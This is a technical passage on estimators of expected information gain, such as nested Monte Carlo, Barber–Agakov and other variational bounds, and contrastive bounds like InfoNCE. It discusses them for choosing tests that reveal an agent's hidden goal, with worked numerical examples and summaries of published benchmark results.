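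Panzeri and Treves suggest using their correction with about as many categories as there are trials per stimulus. They also advise having at least as many categories as stimuli. For a tester with ten goals, a two-valued outcome can provide at most 0.693 of the 2.303 nats needed to identify the goal.

### Information from language model answers

A language model's answers are easier to score when it picks from a short list without reasoning first. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses this to make a language model better at 20 Questions, where it has to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or object. The hidden target corresponds to the goal, and a question to a test.

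At each turn the method samples possible targets from the model, discards those that conflict with earlier answers, and treats the rest as equally likely. It also samples candidate questions. For each question and target, it reads the model's probability for each permitted answer instead of sampling answers. It then computes the EIG as an exact sum over answers, the same estimator that Rainforth and colleagues used for summaries with few values. The only sampling error comes from the limited set of targets.

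Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on 100 targets in each of three categories. Choosing questions by EIG raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over asking the model for a good question. For GPT-4o on the celebrity targets, it rose from 45% to 86%. Scoring questions only by how unpredictable their answers were gave a success rate of 64% in that setting.

That weaker score leaves out the average entropy of the separate predictions. In Bajgar and colleagues' experiments, the same omission sent demonstrations to the jail. Several earlier methods also omit this term by treating the answer as certain once the target is known.

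A tester who counts outcomes can make this mistake by accident. With one sampled answer per target, each row of the table has a single count and therefore zero entropy, so the plug-in estimate equals the entropy of the blend. Over many targets, a yes-or-no question that the model answers at random scores about 0.693 nats instead of zero. With two answers per target, the error is still half as large.

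Reading the answer probabilities avoids this problem, but only if the model answers without reasoning first. Otherwise the tester has to sample several complete answers for each target and count them, which introduces bias.

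## Variational bounds learned from rollouts

Counting treats each outcome as unrelated to the others, so the counts contain no evidence about a trajectory that has never occurred. A trained model can use similarities between trajectories. If coin-seekers tend to leave the main route and wall-seekers don't, the model can apply that pattern to a path that isn't in its training rollouts. The estimators in this section train a model on rollouts and put its probabilities into the EIG formula in place of the unknown ones. Statisticians call this approach *variational* because training varies the model to make a bound on the EIG as tight as possible.

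### A classifier for the goal

The simplest version works for any policy that the tester can run:

1. Run rollouts with every goal's policy, in proportion to the prior, and label each rollout with its goal.
2. Train a classifier $q(g \mid y,d)$ that turns an outcome into a probability for each goal.
3. Run new rollouts. For each one, take the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct goal. The average is the *held-out log loss*.
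4. Subtract the log loss from the entropy of the prior.

The result is an estimate of

$$\mathcal{L}(d) = H[p(g)] + \mathbb{E}_{p(g)\,p(y \mid g,d)}\big[\log q(g \mid y,d)\big].$$

A classifier that always returns the prior scores zero, and one that always assigns probability 1 to the correct $g$ scores $H[p(g)]$, the most information any test can provide.

This score can't exceed the EIG on average. The EIG is the same expression with the true posterior $p(g \mid y,d)$ in place of the classifier, so subtracting one from the other gives

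$$\mathrm{EIG}(d) - \mathcal{L}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid d)}\left[\sum_g p(g \mid y,d)\log\frac{p(g \mid y,d)}{q(g \mid y,d)}\right].$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior to the learned one, which is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. David Barber and Felix Agakov used this bound, now called the Barber–Agakov bound, in 2003 to study communication over noisy channels. In *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019), Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues introduced it to experimental design, along with three other learned estimators.

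The lower bound is valid even if the classifier is poor, for example because it uses only a few features of a trajectory. In the earlier example of an agent that finishes on one of ten squares, if the classifier is given only which half of the row the agent reached, the bound can reach at most 0.082 of the available 0.097 nats.

But the classifier's probabilities have to be right, not just its best guess. In test A, the ideal classifier gives the likelier goal a probability of 0.9. An overconfident classifier that gives it 0.999 makes the same guesses, but its score drops from 0.368 nats to 0.0015. Foster (2021) makes this point about calibration in the doctoral thesis *Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches to Bayesian Experimental Design*, for the problem of choosing among a list of rival models, which has the same structure as choosing among listed goals.

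The thesis contrasts this score with a 2018 method by Hainy and colleagues, who trained random forests (averages of many decision trees) and ranked designs by how often the forest identified the right model. They avoided the log loss because a forest's probabilities are noisy. However, ranking designs by accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by information. For example, suppose the agent reveals its goal with certainty 20% of the time in one test and otherwise does something equally likely under both goals. The best guess is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 30% in test B, but the EIG is higher, at 0.139 nats compared with 0.082.

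### Why the score needs new rollouts

The expectation in the bound is over outcomes that did not influence the classifier. If the tester computes the log loss on the training rollouts, the bound is no longer guaranteed, because the classifier has fit the noise in those rollouts.

The table of counts for test C in the last section, where the true EIG is zero, shows how badly. The most direct classifier sets $q(g \mid y)$ to the share of outcome $y$ that came from goal $g$. On the training rollouts it scores 0.251 nats, which is exactly the plug-in estimate. On new rollouts its log loss is infinite, because outcome 4 came only from goal 1 in the table but will sooner or later come from goal 2. Adding one imaginary rollout per goal to every outcome fixes the zeros:

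| Classifier for test C | Score on training rollouts | Expected score on new rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw shares | 0.251 | $-\infty$ |
| Shares with one added count per goal | 0.135 | −0.048 |

If the tester scores the classifier on its own training data, even the smoothed version gives the worthless test an estimate above test B's true value of 0.082 nats. A negative score on new rollouts is harmless because the tester can replace it with zero, which is always a valid lower bound.

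By a standard result in statistics, a classifier with $P$ parameters and $N$ training rollouts has an expected held-out score about $P/(2N)$ below the best it could reach, and an expected training score about the same amount above it. A table for two goals and ten outcomes has $P = 10$, so with 50 rollouts per goal, both errors are about 0.05 nats. The classifier therefore has an advantage over counting only when it doesn't need a separate parameter for every outcome. For example, a logistic classifier that uses five features of a path to separate two goals has six parameters. With 100 training rollouts, its expected held-out score is about 0.03 nats below the best it could reach, even if the agent has a trillion possible paths.

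Simulation makes overfitting easier to avoid than it is in most machine learning. As Foster's thesis notes, the tester can draw a new batch for every training step, so the classifier never trains on the same example twice. If the tester can't generate enough rollouts for that, cross-validation is a reasonable compromise. The tester splits the rollouts into five parts, trains a classifier on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been scored. Each part's score comes from a classifier that wasn't trained on it, so the average is still a lower bound in expectation. If the tester tries twenty classifiers and picks the one with the best held-out score, that score will be partly due to luck, so the tester must score the chosen classifier on a further batch of rollouts and report that result instead.

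The guarantee also holds only on average. With 100 held-out rollouts, a perfect classifier's score has a standard error of about 0.066 nats in test A and 0.039 nats in test B, so a single score can easily exceed the EIG.

### Learning the outcome's probability instead

For goals in a continuous space, the classifier becomes a probability density over reward functions. That can be hard to learn if a reward function has dozens of components. When the outcome is simpler than the goal, it is easier to learn the overall probability of each outcome, $q(y \mid d)$, and use

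$$\mathcal{U}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{p(g)\,p(y \mid g,d)}\left[\log\frac{p(y \mid g,d)}{q(y \mid d)}\right].$$

This *learned marginal* gives an upper bound, because the score exceeds the EIG by the divergence from $p(y \mid d)$ to $q(y \mid d)$. If the model for test A assigns the two outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 each, the score is 0.388 nats instead of 0.368. New rollouts matter for this bound too, because a marginal fits its own training outcomes too well, which can push the score below the EIG rather than above it.

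The numerator requires a readable policy. If the goals are also listed, the tester can compute the marginal exactly by summing over them, so a learned marginal is useful only when the goals are continuous.

For policies that the tester can only sample, Foster and colleagues learn the numerator as well:

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{p(g)\,p(y \mid g,d)}\left[\log\frac{q_\ell(y \mid g,d)}{q_m(y \mid d)}\right].$$

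The estimate's error is the divergence of the learned marginal $q_m$ from the truth minus the average divergence of the learned likelihood $q_\ell$, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. *Supercharging Simulation-Based Inference for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) notes that the estimate is too high when the marginal is the worse fit and too low when the likelihood is. Foster and colleagues prove that the size of the error is at most the sum of the two divergences, and they train both models by maximum likelihood, which reduces that sum.

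With listed goals there is a simple repair. Instead of learning the marginal separately, the tester can compute it from the learned likelihoods:

$$q_m(y \mid d) = \sum_g p(g)\,q_\ell(y \mid g,d).$$

Multiplying the ratio $q_\ell/q_m$ by the prior then gives probabilities that add up to one over the goals. In other words, the two models together form a goal classifier, and the Barber–Agakov bound applies to it. (Foster and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a longer route.)

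This version suits a language model agent that reasons before it moves. The tester trains a small imitation model on the agent's moves under each goal, then multiplies the probabilities it assigns to the moves in each new trajectory. The environment's probabilities cancel as before. If the agent can see its earlier reasoning, the imitation model should take the earlier moves as input, but a model that ignores them still gives a valid lower bound.

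### Learning a proposal for nested sampling

The remaining estimator keeps the inner loop of nested Monte Carlo but trains a model $q(g \mid y,d)$ to choose the inner goals. It is the importance sampler from the section on nested sampling with a learned proposal:

$$\mathcal{U}(d,M) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y \mid g_0,d) - \log\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{p(g_m)\,p(y \mid g_m,d)}{q(g_m \mid y,d)}\right].$$

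Here $g_0$ is the goal that produced $y$, and the other goals come from the proposal. The estimator gives an upper bound on the EIG for every $M$. The bound never gets looser as $M$ grows and approaches the EIG even if the proposal is imperfect. Foster and colleagues therefore train the proposal with a few inner samples to save compute, then use many more for the final estimate.

A learned posterior can serve both as a classifier and as a proposal. Suppose that in test A it gives the likelier goal a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9. It then gives a lower bound of 0.331 nats as a classifier. The upper bound is 0.412 nats when the learned posterior is the proposal for a single inner sample, compared with 0.879 when the inner goal is sampled from the prior. The tester can therefore bracket the EIG without knowing its true value, 0.368. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed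 and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) describes this single-sample version as the upper counterpart of the Barber–Agakov bound. The upper bound's gap is the same divergence as the Barber–Agakov gap, but with the true and learned posteriors exchanged.

| What the model learns | Average of | Side of the EIG | Readable policy? | Exact in the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal given outcome | $\log q(g \mid y) - \log p(g)$ | Below | No | Only if the model can match the posterior |
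| Overall outcome probability | $\log p(y \mid g) - \log q(y)$ | Above | Yes | Only if the model can match the marginal |
| Outcome probability, overall and per goal | $\log q_\ell(y \mid g) - \log q_m(y)$ | Either; below if $q_m$ is the sum over listed goals | No | Only if both models can match, or their errors cancel |
| Proposal for inner goals | $\log p(y \mid g)$ minus the log of the weighted inner average | Above | Yes | Yes, as $M$ grows |

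### From $N \times M$ to $N + M$

Nested Monte Carlo needs $N \times M$ probability calculations because it starts from scratch for every outcome, even one almost the same as the last. With a learned model, samples from one outcome also improve the estimates for others. If training uses $M$ samples and scoring uses $N$, the total is $N + M$. Foster and colleagues show that the typical error falls as $T^{-1/2}$ in the total computation $T$, the ordinary Monte Carlo rate, compared with $T^{-1/3}$ for nested sampling.

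In Test A, the best nested split of 10,000 probability calculations used 588 rollouts and had a typical error of 0.035 nats. If the tester instead uses half of 588 rollouts to learn how often each outcome occurs and the other half to score, the typical error is about 0.038 nats, with only 294 probability calculations. With 10,000 rollouts, this method would reduce the error to 0.009 nats. The method mainly reduces the number of probability calculations. It helps much less when rollouts take most of the compute, because the training samples are rollouts too.

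The faster rate comes with a qualification: the estimate converges to the best value that the model can represent, which may not be the EIG. Let $B(\phi)$ be the exact value of the bound when the model has settings $\phi$, $\hat\phi$ the settings that training found, and $\phi^*$ the best possible ones. Foster and colleagues split the error as

$$\big|\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}} - \mathrm{EIG}\big| \le \underbrace{\big|\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}} - B(\hat\phi)\big|}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\big|B(\hat\phi) - B(\phi^*)\big|}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{\big|B(\phi^*) - \mathrm{EIG}\big|}_{\text{model family}}.$$

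More scoring rollouts reduce the sampling error, and more training reduces the training error. Reducing the model-family error requires a richer model or, with the learned proposal, a larger $M$.

The ten-square example can be repeated with a classifier whose only input is which half of the row the agent reached. With 100 rollouts for training and 100 for scoring, the sampling error is about 0.039 nats, the training error 0.010 and the model-family error 0.015. With 5,000 of each, the sampling and training errors fall to 0.005 and 0.0002, but the model-family error stays at 0.015. A better classifier is worth building only in the second case, where the model-family error is the largest of the three.

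A tester can find out which part of the error is largest. The spread of the scores over held-out rollouts gives the sampling error. If the held-out score keeps rising as training rollouts are added, training is incomplete. If it has levelled off, the tester can try a richer model. The proof of the rates assumes a training problem with a single well-behaved optimum, which neural networks don't have. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that training may settle on a worse solution and leave a permanent extra error.

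### Accuracy in benchmarks

Foster and colleagues tested the estimators on four problems where they could calculate the true EIG or approximate it closely:

- In the *A/B test*, an experimenter divides ten participants between two groups, which gives 11 possible designs. Everything is Gaussian.
- In the *preference* problem, an experimenter offers a price to learn what a good is worth to someone. The answers are noisy and cut off at both ends of a scale.
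- In the *mixed effects* problem, people compare pictures, and the experimenter wants the tastes they share but not the differences between individuals.
- In the *extrapolation* problem, a yes-or-no observation at one point has to predict the answer at another.

Only the first two have likelihoods that the experimenter can compute, the equivalent of readable policies. Each estimator had 10 seconds of computation, or 60 on mixed effects. The table gives the squared bias from five runs, averaged over designs. It includes two earlier methods that need only samples. LFIRE estimates the log ratio by logistic regression separately for each simulated pair. The Donsker–Varadhan bound is another lower bound, which people often train with neural networks.

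| Estimator | A/B test | Preference | Mixed effects | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned posterior | 0.0133 | 0.0426 | 0.0023 | 0.00012 |
| Learned marginal | 0.0745 | 0.0011 | – | – |
| Learned proposal | 0.0034 | 0.0042 | – | – |
| Learned marginal and likelihood | – | – | 0.0031 | 0.000007 |
| Nested Monte Carlo | 4.70 | 0.0760 | – | – |
| Laplace approximation | 0.0002 | 0.0842 | – | – |
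| LFIRE | 2.29 | 0.130 | 0.141 | – |
| Donsker–Varadhan | 4.34 | 0.0923 | 0.0091 | 0.000008 |

A squared bias of 4.70 means that nested Monte Carlo was typically off by about 2.2 nats in the A/B test. The true EIG ranges from 1.77 nats, with nobody in group A, to 4.54 nats, with five people in each group, so the error was nearly as large as the whole range. The learned posterior was off by about 0.12 nats and the learned proposal by about 0.06. The Laplace approximation did best because the posterior is exactly Gaussian. On the preference problem, where the posterior isn't Gaussian, the Laplace approximation did slightly worse than nested Monte Carlo.

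The split into three errors explains much of the pattern. In the A/B test, the posterior and marginal models could both match the truth exactly, so only training and sampling error remained. The posterior probably did better because it describes two unknown quantities, whereas the marginal describes ten measurements. In the preference problem, only the marginal model could match the truth, and the marginal did better. On mixed effects, the estimator that learns both the marginal and the likelihood had slightly more bias than the one that learns the posterior, but its total error was smaller because it had about a fiftieth of the variance.

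Foster and colleagues also tried different splits of a fixed budget of 5,000 steps between training and scoring on one A/B design. Error was lowest when 50% to 90% of the steps went to training. With a fixed amount of training, extra scoring samples soon stopped helping. The learned proposal kept improving because its inner samples continued to remove bias, though at the slower nested rate.

In a smaller experiment, Foster and colleagues replaced sampling with exact sums and numerical integration to test the effect of the model family alone. An infection spreads through ten people at an unknown rate, and the experimenter chooses two times at which to count cases. A posterior with a suitable skewed shape had errors of around 0.001 on a scale where the best design scores 1. A truncated bell curve was less accurate, and a Laplace approximation with the same truncated shape had errors about 30%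 larger than the truncated bell curve's. Both still led to designs with a high EIG.

The way a tester fits a continuous posterior also affects the EIG estimate. Minimising the log loss makes the model cover every goal that could have produced the outcome. Most variational methods minimise the divergence in the other direction, which favours a model that fits one peak well and ignores the rest. Foster and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a posterior with two peaks and slowly moved the peaks apart. At a separation of about 3.18, the reverse fit switched abruptly from covering both peaks to covering one, and a quantity used directly in the EIG estimate jumped at the same point. Two nearly identical levels could therefore receive very different scores. This problem does not arise when the possible goals are listed, because a classifier can represent any set of probabilities over a list.

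### Choosing one test after another

After watching the real agent once, the tester has new beliefs and needs new scores. The tester can reuse a goal classifier without retraining it by multiplying each goal's probability by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, rescaling the results to add up to one, and reweighting the held-out rollouts in the same way. For continuous goals and readable policies, Foster and colleagues avoid computing the density of the updated beliefs. Its difficult part is a constant shared by every candidate test, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking.

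An adaptive experiment with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used the learned marginal and likelihood. Participants compared pairs of cartoon faces that differed in mouth and eyebrows. Before each question, the system had 30 seconds to update its model, score all 36 possible pairs and pick the next one. Over ten repetitions, each with eight participants answering ten questions, the chosen questions left less uncertainty than random ones. The experiment included no comparison with nested sampling, so the size of this improvement is hard to interpret as a test of the estimator.

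A second experiment made that comparison, on a problem close to inferring an agent's goal. A simulated agent chose between two baskets, each containing quantities of three goods, and the experimenter tried to recover the agent's utility function. The experimenter learned almost nothing from random baskets, since the better basket was usually obvious or the agent's answer was very noisy. Baskets chosen with the learned marginal reduced the uncertainty faster than baskets chosen with nested Monte Carlo in the same computing time. Nested Monte Carlo did worst at the start, when the beliefs were still broad and few sampled utility functions fitted any given answer.

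Speed is still a reason to use the method. *Active Inference with People* (2026) adopts the learned marginal for experiments that choose each participant's next task in real time. In *Variational Information Planning for Sequential Decision Making*, Pacheco and Fisher (2019) developed a related scheme that maintains a variational bound on mutual information from one decision to the next. The scheme matched or beat more computationally intensive methods on sensor selection, experiment design and active learning.

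### One model for every test

Foster and colleagues trained a separate model for each design, which is still common. For example, *Variational Goal-Oriented Optimal Experimental Design for Mixed-Distribution Quantities of Interest* (2026), which plans experiments on the safety of rolling ships, refits its learned posterior every time the design changes. For the study of 10 goals and 200 tests, this approach would require 200 classifiers, each trained on 500 rollouts minus those the tester sets aside for scoring.

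Separate fits can need far more data than that. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires et al., 2026) compared many methods that learn the log ratio from samples alone. Each method scored designs for a linear experiment with three unknown parameters and a known EIG, and was refitted for every design on 10,000 samples. The best methods put about 98% of pairs of designs in the right order. A plain classifier trained to tell samples from two distributions apart ordered about 90% correctly, and the worst method about 70%. At 10,000 rollouts per test, 200 tests would take two million rollouts, twenty times the study's budget.

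*Design amortization* trains one model $q(g \mid y,d)$ for all the tests instead of a separate model for each. The model takes a description of the test, such as the layout of a level, as part of its input. It trains on all 100,000 rollouts instead of 500, and what it learns from one level carries over to similar ones.

Kennamer, Walton and Ihler (2022), in *Design Amortization for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, compared a shared neural network with separate simple models on 50 random designs for a linear experiment. The shared network took 293 seconds and the separate models 920. All but two of the 293 seconds went into training, so another 50 designs would have been almost free. The network's scores were also much closer to the true EIG. Its highest score belonged to the best design, whereas the separate models would have chosen the sixth best. (Sharing may not deserve all the credit,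 because the network was also a more flexible model. But Foster and colleagues used the same simple form in their A/B test because it can match the posterior of a linear Gaussian problem, so the looser scores probably came from training.)

Kennamer and colleagues trained the network only on the Barber–Agakov bound, which needs no inner loop, and then used it as a proposal for nested sampling. With 31 inner samples for each of 1,000 outcomes, this gave nearly exact values on the linear problems. Plain nested sampling was much less accurate on the harder problems, even with 167 times as many samples.

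A shared model won't fit every test equally well. Suppose 190 of the 200 levels are corridors and ten contain locked doors. The model is trained on few rollouts with doors, so it may treat an agent's choice of door as weaker evidence than it is. If test A is one of those ten levels and the model gives the likelier goal a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9, test A scores 0.252 nats instead of 0.368. A corridor level with a true EIG of 0.307 nats would outrank it if the model fitted the corridor perfectly. Test A's score would be lower only because levels like it were rare in training.

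The log loss alone can't reveal this, because a high loss on a level may mean either that the outcomes carry little information or that the model infers poorly from them. If the policies are readable, the tester can also compute an upper bound and look for levels where the two bounds are far apart. Otherwise, a sensible precaution is to keep training on the most promising levels and a few unusual ones, and check whether their held-out scores rise.

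A system that trains the model and the choice of tests together might also drift towards tests that are easy to fit instead of informative ones. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) raises this objection and gives two replies. The first is that the score is a valid lower bound, and the second is that, on a problem with a known answer, the learned bound found the best design with far fewer samples than nested Monte Carlo. The first reply only partly answers the objection, because a lower bound guarantees that the chosen test is at least as informative as its score, but the system may still miss a better test that the model fits badly.

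*Bayesian Experimental Design via Score Matching* (2026) separates the two kinds of training. It notes that the posterior depends on which tests were run and their outcomes, not on the rule that selected them. A tester can therefore train one approximation in advance over a wide range of tests and keep it fixed while searching for the best test. The search then can't influence the fit, although the approximation may still be more accurate for some tests than for others.

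The largest recent comparison, *TestBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026), favours the learned posterior. On eight tasks, it tested several methods for planning whole sequences of experiments, with 12 hours of training for each method on identical hardware. No method was best on every task, but training a learned posterior jointly with the plan, which researchers had rarely included as a baseline, was highly competitive. Details of the networks mattered as much as the choice of method. Adding the current step number to one planner's inputs raised its information gain from 5.7 to 14.3 nats on a task about locating hidden sources. That planner was trained on a contrastive bound, whose built-in ceiling also limited the planner's progress.

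## Contrastive bounds and their ceiling

Nested Monte Carlo overestimates the information gain when none of its inner goals could plausibly have produced the outcome, because the denominator is then close to zero. But the tester always knows which goal did produce the outcome, and *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments* (Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues, 2020) includes that goal in the average. The estimate is then too low on average instead of too high, and no single outcome can contribute more than a fixed amount.

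### The prior contrastive bound

For one test, *prior contrastive estimation* takes five steps:

1. Draw a goal $g_0$ from the prior, run a rollout with its policy and record the outcome $y$.
2. Draw $L$ more goals from the prior. These are the *contrasts*.
3. Compute the probability of $y$ under all $L+1$ goals.
4. Divide the probability under $g_0$ by the average of all $L+1$ probabilities, and take the logarithm.
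5. Repeat for many outcomes and average.

As a formula, the average value is

$$\mathcal{C}(d,L) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y \mid g_0,d)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} p(y \mid g_\ell,d)}\right].$$

Like nested Monte Carlo, this requires a readable policy and one rollout per outcome.

A guessing game explains both the direction of the error and the ceiling. Shuffle the $L+1$ goals into a list, show someone the list and the outcome, and ask which goal produced it. Let $z$ be the position of the correct goal. Before seeing the outcome, the player can only guess at random, so the entropy of $z$ is $\log(L+1)$. Afterwards, Bayes' rule gives

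$$p(z = i \mid y, \text{list}) = \frac{p(y \mid g_i,d)}{\sum_j p(y \mid g_j,d)}.$$

The logarithm in step 4 is therefore $\log(L+1)$ plus the log probability that an ideal player gives to the correct position. Averaged over many games, it is the information that the outcome provides about $z$. This information can't exceed the entropy of $z$, so the score can't exceed $\log(L+1)$.

To see that the score is also a lower bound on the EIG, note that the outcome depends on the list and the position only through the goal at that position. Its information about both together is therefore the EIG, and the chain rule splits this into two parts:

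$$\mathrm{EIG}(d) = I(y;\text{list}) + I(y; z \mid \text{list}).$$

The last term is the contrastive score. The other term is the information the outcome gives about which goals are on the list, and it is never negative. Foster and colleagues write the same gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also prove that the bound never falls as $L$ grows and approaches the EIG in the limit.

### Eight goals and three contrasts

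Suppose there are eight equally likely goals. In one test, each goal leads to a different outcome, so the outcome identifies the goal and the EIG is $\log 8 = 2.079$ nats. In another, the goals split into two groups of four and the outcome reveals only the group, so the EIG is $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats.

With three contrasts, the ceiling is $\log 4 = 1.386$ nats. The identifying test averages less than this because there is a 33% chance that at least one contrast duplicates the true goal. If $k$ of the three contrasts predict the same outcome as the true goal, the score is $\log 4 - \log(1+k)$. Averaging over $k$ gives 1.140 nats for the identifying test and 0.541 for the other test.

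| Contrasts $L$ | Ceiling (nats) | Test that identifies the goal (EIG 2.079) | Test that splits the goals (EIG 0.693) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.386 | 1.140 | 0.541 |
| 7 | 2.079 | 1.557 | 0.626 |
| 31 | 3.466 | 1.962 | 0.677 |

The better test still scores higher, but with three contrasts the gap is 0.598 nats instead of 1.386. The row for $L = 7$ shows that the bound can be half a nat too low even when its ceiling is as high as the true EIG.

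Contrasts are unnecessary for a list of eight goals, since summing over the list gives the exact answer. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies this to language models that plan experiments. When the possible hypotheses and answers can all be listed, it replaces the single-sample score with an exact sum, which removes the sampling error.

### A bias that mirrors the nested one

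Write $r_\ell$ for the ratio $p(y \mid g_\ell,d)/p(y \mid d)$. The contrastive bound falls short of the EIG by the average of $\log\big(\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_\ell r_\ell\big)$. Two effects determine its size. Each contrast's ratio averages 1, but the true goal's ratio averages $1 + X$, where $X$ is the constant from the nested estimator's bias. Including the true goal therefore raises the mean of the ratios by about $X/L$. The curvature of the logarithm takes back half of that, just as it produces a bias of $X/(2M)$ in the nested estimator. What remains is

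$$\mathcal{C}(d,L) - \mathrm{EIG}(d) \approx -\frac{X}{2L}.$$

To leading order, nested Monte Carlo with $L$ inner goals overestimates the expected information gain by as much as the contrastive bound underestimates it. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) proves that the contrastive gap never exceeds $X/(L+1)$, about twice the leading term. For the identifying test with three contrasts, $X/(L+1)$ is 1.75 nats, the leading term is 1.17, and the actual gap is 0.94.

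A tester can compute both bounds from the same probabilities, since the only difference is whether the true goal is in the denominator. The exact averages for test A, with a true EIG of 0.368 nats, are:

| $L$ | Contrastive bound | Nested estimate | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.879 | 0.532 |
| 2 | 0.249 | 0.623 | 0.436 |
| 5 | 0.312 | 0.449 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.338 | 0.404 | 0.371 |

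The midpoint converges faster than either bound because their leading errors cancel, although it is no longer a bound itself.

Sharing goals between the loops, as in nested sampling, further reduces the computation needed for the pair. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) show in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that keeping an outcome's own goal in the shared average gives a lower bound, and leaving it out gives an upper bound. Huan and Marzouk's shared-sample estimator from 2011 keeps the goal in, so it is an early version of the contrastive bound. With test A's constants and 588 shared goals, the two bounds are only about 0.001 nats apart. That gap measures the remaining bias. It does not include the noise from using 588 outcomes, which is still about 0.03 nats and moves both bounds together.

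The pair of bounds is much less useful when some outcomes are possible under some goals but impossible under others. In the eight-goal example, the nested average is infinite for both tests, so it gives no finite upper bound. With a list of $K$ goals, the tester can use $\log K$ as the upper bound instead. With continuous goals and near-deterministic policies, the nested upper bound may be too erratic to use, though the contrastive bound remains stable.

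### Contrasts from a learned proposal

Contrasts from the prior are inefficient for the same reason as inner samples from the prior: most of them may be hopeless explanations of the outcome. *Adaptive contrastive estimation* draws them from a learned proposal $q(g \mid y)$ and corrects for the change:

$$\mathcal{A}(d,L) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y \mid g_0,d)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\frac{p(g_\ell)\,p(y \mid g_\ell,d)}{q(g_\ell \mid y)}}\right].$$

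With no contrasts, this bound equals the learned posterior bound. If the proposal equals the true posterior, the bound is exact for any number of contrasts $L$. Otherwise, adding contrasts compensates for the proposal's errors.

In test A, the imperfect proposal from the last section bounded the EIG between 0.331 and 0.412 nats. One contrast from that proposal raised the lower bound to 0.351, compared with 0.184 for one contrast from the prior.

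A good proposal also raises the ceiling. Every term in the denominator's sum is positive, so the sum is at least as large as the true goal's term. Therefore $\mathcal{A}(d,L)$ can't exceed $\log(L+1)$ plus the learned posterior bound. The contrastive bound can reach 20 nats without hundreds of millions of contrasts if the learned posterior bound already provides most of the 20.

### Critics for policies that can only be sampled

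For a policy that isn't readable, the tester can train a *critic*, a function $f(g,y)$ that scores how well a goal fits an outcome. The best-known bound of this kind is *InfoNCE* (the last three letters stand for noise-contrastive estimation), which researchers first used to train neural networks to represent images and sound. With a batch of $B$ simulated pairs of goals and outcomes, it is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{NCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{f(g_i,y_i)}}{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{f(g_j,y_i)}}\right].$$

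The contrasts need no extra rollouts, because the tester pairs each outcome with the other goals in the batch. Poole and colleagues gave the first proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound. They also showed that the best critic is $\log p(y \mid g)$ plus any function of $y$, and with that critic InfoNCE equals the prior contrastive bound with $L = B-1$. The ceiling of InfoNCE is therefore $\log B$, however good the critic is.

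The *NWJ* bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, has no such ceiling:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{NWJ}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(g)\,p(y \mid g)}\big[f(g,y)\big] - e^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(g)\,p(y)}\big[e^{f(g,y)}\big].$$

The right-hand average is over goals and outcomes drawn separately, so the goal usually didn't produce the outcome. At the best critic, $f = 1 + \log\frac{p(y \mid g)}{p(y)}$, the bound equals the EIG, but the exponential makes the right-hand average hard to estimate. With $N$ separate pairs, the variance of that average is exactly $X/N$, where $X$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{EIG}} - 1$. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) states the resulting minimum variance, $(e^{\mathrm{EIG}}-1)/N$. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) proves a similar result for MINE, a related method, and concludes that batch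 size must grow exponentially with the information to keep the noise constant.

With a perfect critic and 100 outcomes from the eight-goal test that identifies the goal, the contrastive score with three contrasts averages 1.14 nats with a standard error of 0.04. NWJ is much closer to the truth in this case, averaging the correct 2.08 nats with a standard error of 0.26. For the drug-dosing experiment, which has an EIG of 10.7 nats, NWJ would need at least 4.4 million pairs for a standard error of 0.1, and InfoNCE would need batches of over 44,000 for its ceiling to reach the true EIG.

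Poole and colleagues also construct bounds between InfoNCE and NWJ, with a parameter $\alpha$ that raises InfoNCE's ceiling to $\log(B/\alpha)$. Setting $\alpha = 0.1$ adds 2.3 nats to the ceiling but brings back some of NWJ's variance.

None of this helps much when the list of goals is short. In that case, the tester can apply the critic to every goal and weight the results by the prior, which turns the critic into a goal classifier. This gives the learned posterior bound, whose only ceiling is $\log K$.

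### Using the bounds to search for a test

Foster and colleagues wanted a lower bound mainly so they could improve the experiment and the estimate together. If a test has adjustable settings, such as the position of a coin, a computer can repeatedly nudge the settings and the proposal to raise the bound. An upper bound wouldn't work because tightening it means lowering it, while searching for a better test means raising it.

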